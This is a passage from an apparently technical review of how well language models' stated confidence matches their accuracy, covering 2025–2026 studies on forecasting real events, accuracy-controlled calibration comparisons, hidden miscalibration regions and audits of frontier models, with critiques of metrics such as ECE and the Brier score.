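The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is right. A model that always made the best guess and never changed its confidence would have a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty. The reasoning models had a lower ECE than the other group but almost the same accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. However, the two groups also differ in age, size and developer, and some models may have seen the life tables in training.

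Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found a similar pattern in nine models on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered once in its own words and once with a choice of four options. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Questions | Accuracy, own words | ECE, own words | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
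| FaVIQ (medium) | 56.2% | 0.315 | 81.4% | 0.036 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% | 0.071 | 95.6% | 0.083 |

Answer options made every set easier and removed most of the calibration error on the two harder sets, but ECE rose slightly on TriviaQA. GPT-4o's error rate there was about 0.045, and overconfidence can account for at most that much of the 0.083 ECE, so at least 0.038 must be underconfidence, which fits the hard-easy effect. Chhikara's suggestion that the options inflated the model's confidence therefore can't fully explain the result.

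Faulty questions can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard academic questions, some of which had errors. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the set and revised faulty questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%, though it was still far too confident. On the revised questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

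### Forecasting 300 real events

A model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark during training. Its confidence then partly reflects memory, and good calibration on that benchmark may not carry over to new questions. Asking about events after the training data ends limits this problem. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,531 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on events such as elections and sports results. The exchange's rules settle each outcome. Nel then drew 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. Some models may still have had relevant information, since the cutoffs are those stated by the developers and some events may have been nearly certain before October.

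According to the paper, all five models were overconfident, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was by far the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.395. However, much of that error seems to come from GPT-5.2 reporting the wrong probability. The models were supposed to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It apparently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes".

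Two of the paper's figures support this reading. Its reliability table gives an accuracy of 33.7% for GPT-5.2's forecasts above 90%, but that figure is the share of events that happened. Elsewhere, the paper reports that only 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers at that confidence were wrong. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen also seem to have mixed the two meanings, while Claude mostly followed the instruction.

The paper's figures for mean confidence largely avoid the problem, because they count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". Subtracting accuracy from them gives a different picture:

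| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 81.7% | 16.0 |

The general finding of overconfidence mostly holds, but GPT-5.2 is no longer an outlier. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration and that four of the five models forecast worse than someone who always gives the overall frequency of "yes". Both conclusions depend on the misread numbers. The first would be weak anyway, because Nel compares different companies' models rather than one model with and without reasoning.

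Three hundred questions are too few for a detailed ranking. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so Claude's overconfidence of 4.5 points could be due to chance. The difference between Claude and Qwen is probably real, but the differences between neighbours in the table may not be. ECE is even less precise, because with ten bins a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.06.

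### When the more accurate model looks better calibrated

Suppose two models state 90% confidence on every answer. One is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30, so the first looks much better calibrated, although both state confidence in the same way. Neither model's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so both have an AUROC of 0.5.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this confounds most comparisons between language models. If a model always states confidence q and has accuracy a, then

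ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

where the Brier score covers only the chosen answer. For q = 0.9, it is 0.13 for the first model and 0.33 for the second. Both measures improve with accuracy as long as an overconfident model doesn't change what it states. (The bias from binning that also depends on accuracy is a separate problem, caused by limited test data.)

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Nearly all its stated confidences were close to certainty, and their AUROC was only 0.56. When the researchers instead asked each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as confidence, AUROC rose to 0.83. The model's stated confidences in different answers to the same question added up to far more than 100%, as in Sanz-Guerrero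 and colleagues' tests.

Yang and colleagues propose a framework called ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation, that compares two models in three ways:

- **Matched questions.** The comparison keeps only questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. This typically left 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.
- **Matched accuracy.** The comparison keeps all questions but gives the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight, and its right answers less, until its accuracy equals the other model's.
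- **Matched answers.** Both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains the answers of each.

In the example, the second method multiplies the weight of the first model's right answers by 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 and of its wrong answers by 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67. The first model then has an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 0.30, the same as the other model. The first method can show whether a larger model is more confident than a smaller one on questions that both get wrong. The third can show whether a model states more confidence in its own answers, as the chat models did when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers between turns.

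### Advantages that weaken or reverse

Yang and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. They also compared Qwen3 and GPT-OSS with more and less reasoning. They used five benchmarks and measured confidence in three ways: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement between repeated answers. Before any controls were applied, larger advantages in accuracy tended to come with larger advantages in ECE.

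They then counted how often the better-calibrated model became the worse one after a control was applied. For larger versus smaller models, this happened in 0% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the method and kind of confidence. The 53% was for ECE rankings with stated confidence and matched accuracy. For reasoning versus non-reasoning models, the rate reached 60% with stated confidence and 65% with repeated answers. Two unrelated rankings would disagree about half the time, so in these cases the original ranking was almost useless for predicting the controlled one.

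Even a small reversal counts, because only the direction of the difference matters. But most reversals were not just noise. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, the two differences kept opposite signs with a median probability of 92%. The results show that much of the apparent calibration advantage of larger models and reasoning models came from higher accuracy, not that these models are worse calibrated.

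On MMLU-Pro, half of the comparisons kept the same winner under all three controls, compared with 21 to 25% on the other four benchmarks. This gives some support to Tao and colleagues' results, which came from MMLU-Pro, though they didn't apply such controls. LifeEval also supports an advantage for reasoning models, since its two groups of models had nearly equal accuracy from the start.

### What the controls can remove

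Controlling for accuracy can also make a well-calibrated model look bad. Consider a larger model that is right 85% of the time and always states 85%, and a smaller one that is right 60% of the time and always states 70%:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | ECE with accuracy matched at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Smaller | 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The larger model is perfectly calibrated, but matching accuracy reverses the ranking. The weights make its test harder, but the model cannot lower its confidence in response, as it might on questions that really were harder. Some of the reversals Yang and colleagues found could therefore come from the accuracy matching.

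Comparing models on matched questions excludes every question that only one of them answered correctly, which is where the choice between them matters most to users. Comparing them on matched answers tests how well each model judges a set of proposed answers, but most users see only the model's own answer and its stated confidence.

The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a model for medical questions benefits when 90% confidence means 85% accuracy instead of 60%, whatever the reason, so uncontrolled ECE on realistic questions is more relevant to them. A control is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improved a model's self-assessment. AUROC is useful in both cases because giving more weight to wrong answers doesn't change it. Yang and colleagues intend their controls to supplement ordinary ECE. They haven't tested closed models or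 whether the controlled rankings predict which model works better in practice.

### Errors that one average hides

Even when an audit controls for accuracy, large errors can cancel between groups and leave a single ECE low, as in Gupta and Ramdas's hypothetical example of two kinds of patient. Auditors can find these errors by testing groups separately, but only if they know which groups to compare.

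Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that finds the groups itself. It estimates, for each input x,

δ(x) = probability of being correct on x − confidence on x

A negative δ(x) means overconfidence. A single right or wrong answer is weak evidence about δ(x), so the method averages over similar inputs. It trains a small network to map inputs so that neighbours have similar calibration errors, and a penalty keeps neighbourhoods from becoming so small that they reflect only chance. The researchers then checked the estimated regions on held-out data.

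The audit applied the method to 12 base models on four datasets, for 48 combinations. In 18 of these, smooth ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions (overconfident or underconfident) than across the whole dataset. The worse region contained 41% of the test inputs on average. Temperature scaling lowered the overall error but often harmed inputs that were already well calibrated. Corrections based on the method's map of these regions reduced errors in both without harming those inputs.

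In several model families, miscalibration varied more across inputs as the models grew. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models improve faster in some domains than in others. A larger model could then have an overall ECE no higher than a smaller model's but worse errors in particular areas. The study used the probabilities of base models, so it leaves open whether stated confidence in chat models follows the same trend.

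Stated confidence varies between kinds of input. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a version of MMLU in African languages. In English, stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probabilities.

### Audits of models from 2026

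ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 new questions for ConfidenceBench and kept them private. A quarter were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Random guessing at 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% but were right more often, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

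ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning improve calibration. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. But they treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, and it also rewards accuracy. A human volunteer shows the difference. With internet access and a minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 82.7% right. Someone who always stated their overall accuracy would score 0.208 at the volunteer's level and 0.143 at Gemini's, so the volunteer's confidence improved the score far more.

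Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on finance documents. The models had to combine facts from several files, first with only the relevant files and then with many irrelevant ones added. A separate, easier test asked them to read charts. Each cell gives mean stated confidence and then accuracy:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
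| Charts | 97.9% / 97.1% | 89.3% / 97.1% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% / 82.9% | 91.8% / 89.4% |
| Documents, all files | 97.7% / 78.9% | 88.2% / 80.5% |

Both models' confidence hardly changed as the tasks got harder, which is the hard-easy effect again. Fable 5 was underconfident on charts and overconfident when the documents included irrelevant files. GPT-5.6 Sol went from nearly calibrated to overconfident by about 19 percentage points. The exact gaps are uncertain because each model answered only 41 document questions, three times each. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, which exaggerates overconfidence. Sánchez found fewer confident mistakes after a provisional regrading, but many remained.

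Results for the same model can differ greatly between audits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, while some models from a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the confidence of five of six frontier models was not a useful guide to which of their answers were right. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between the models, so a stated confidence of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

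The largest gap comes from the hardest questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%, for an ECE of 0.513. Part of this gap comes from letting the model choose the problems. If its estimates are noisy, many of the problems that pass the 50% threshold will be ones whose chances it overestimated, so the result doesn't show how well it would judge conjectures someone else picked.
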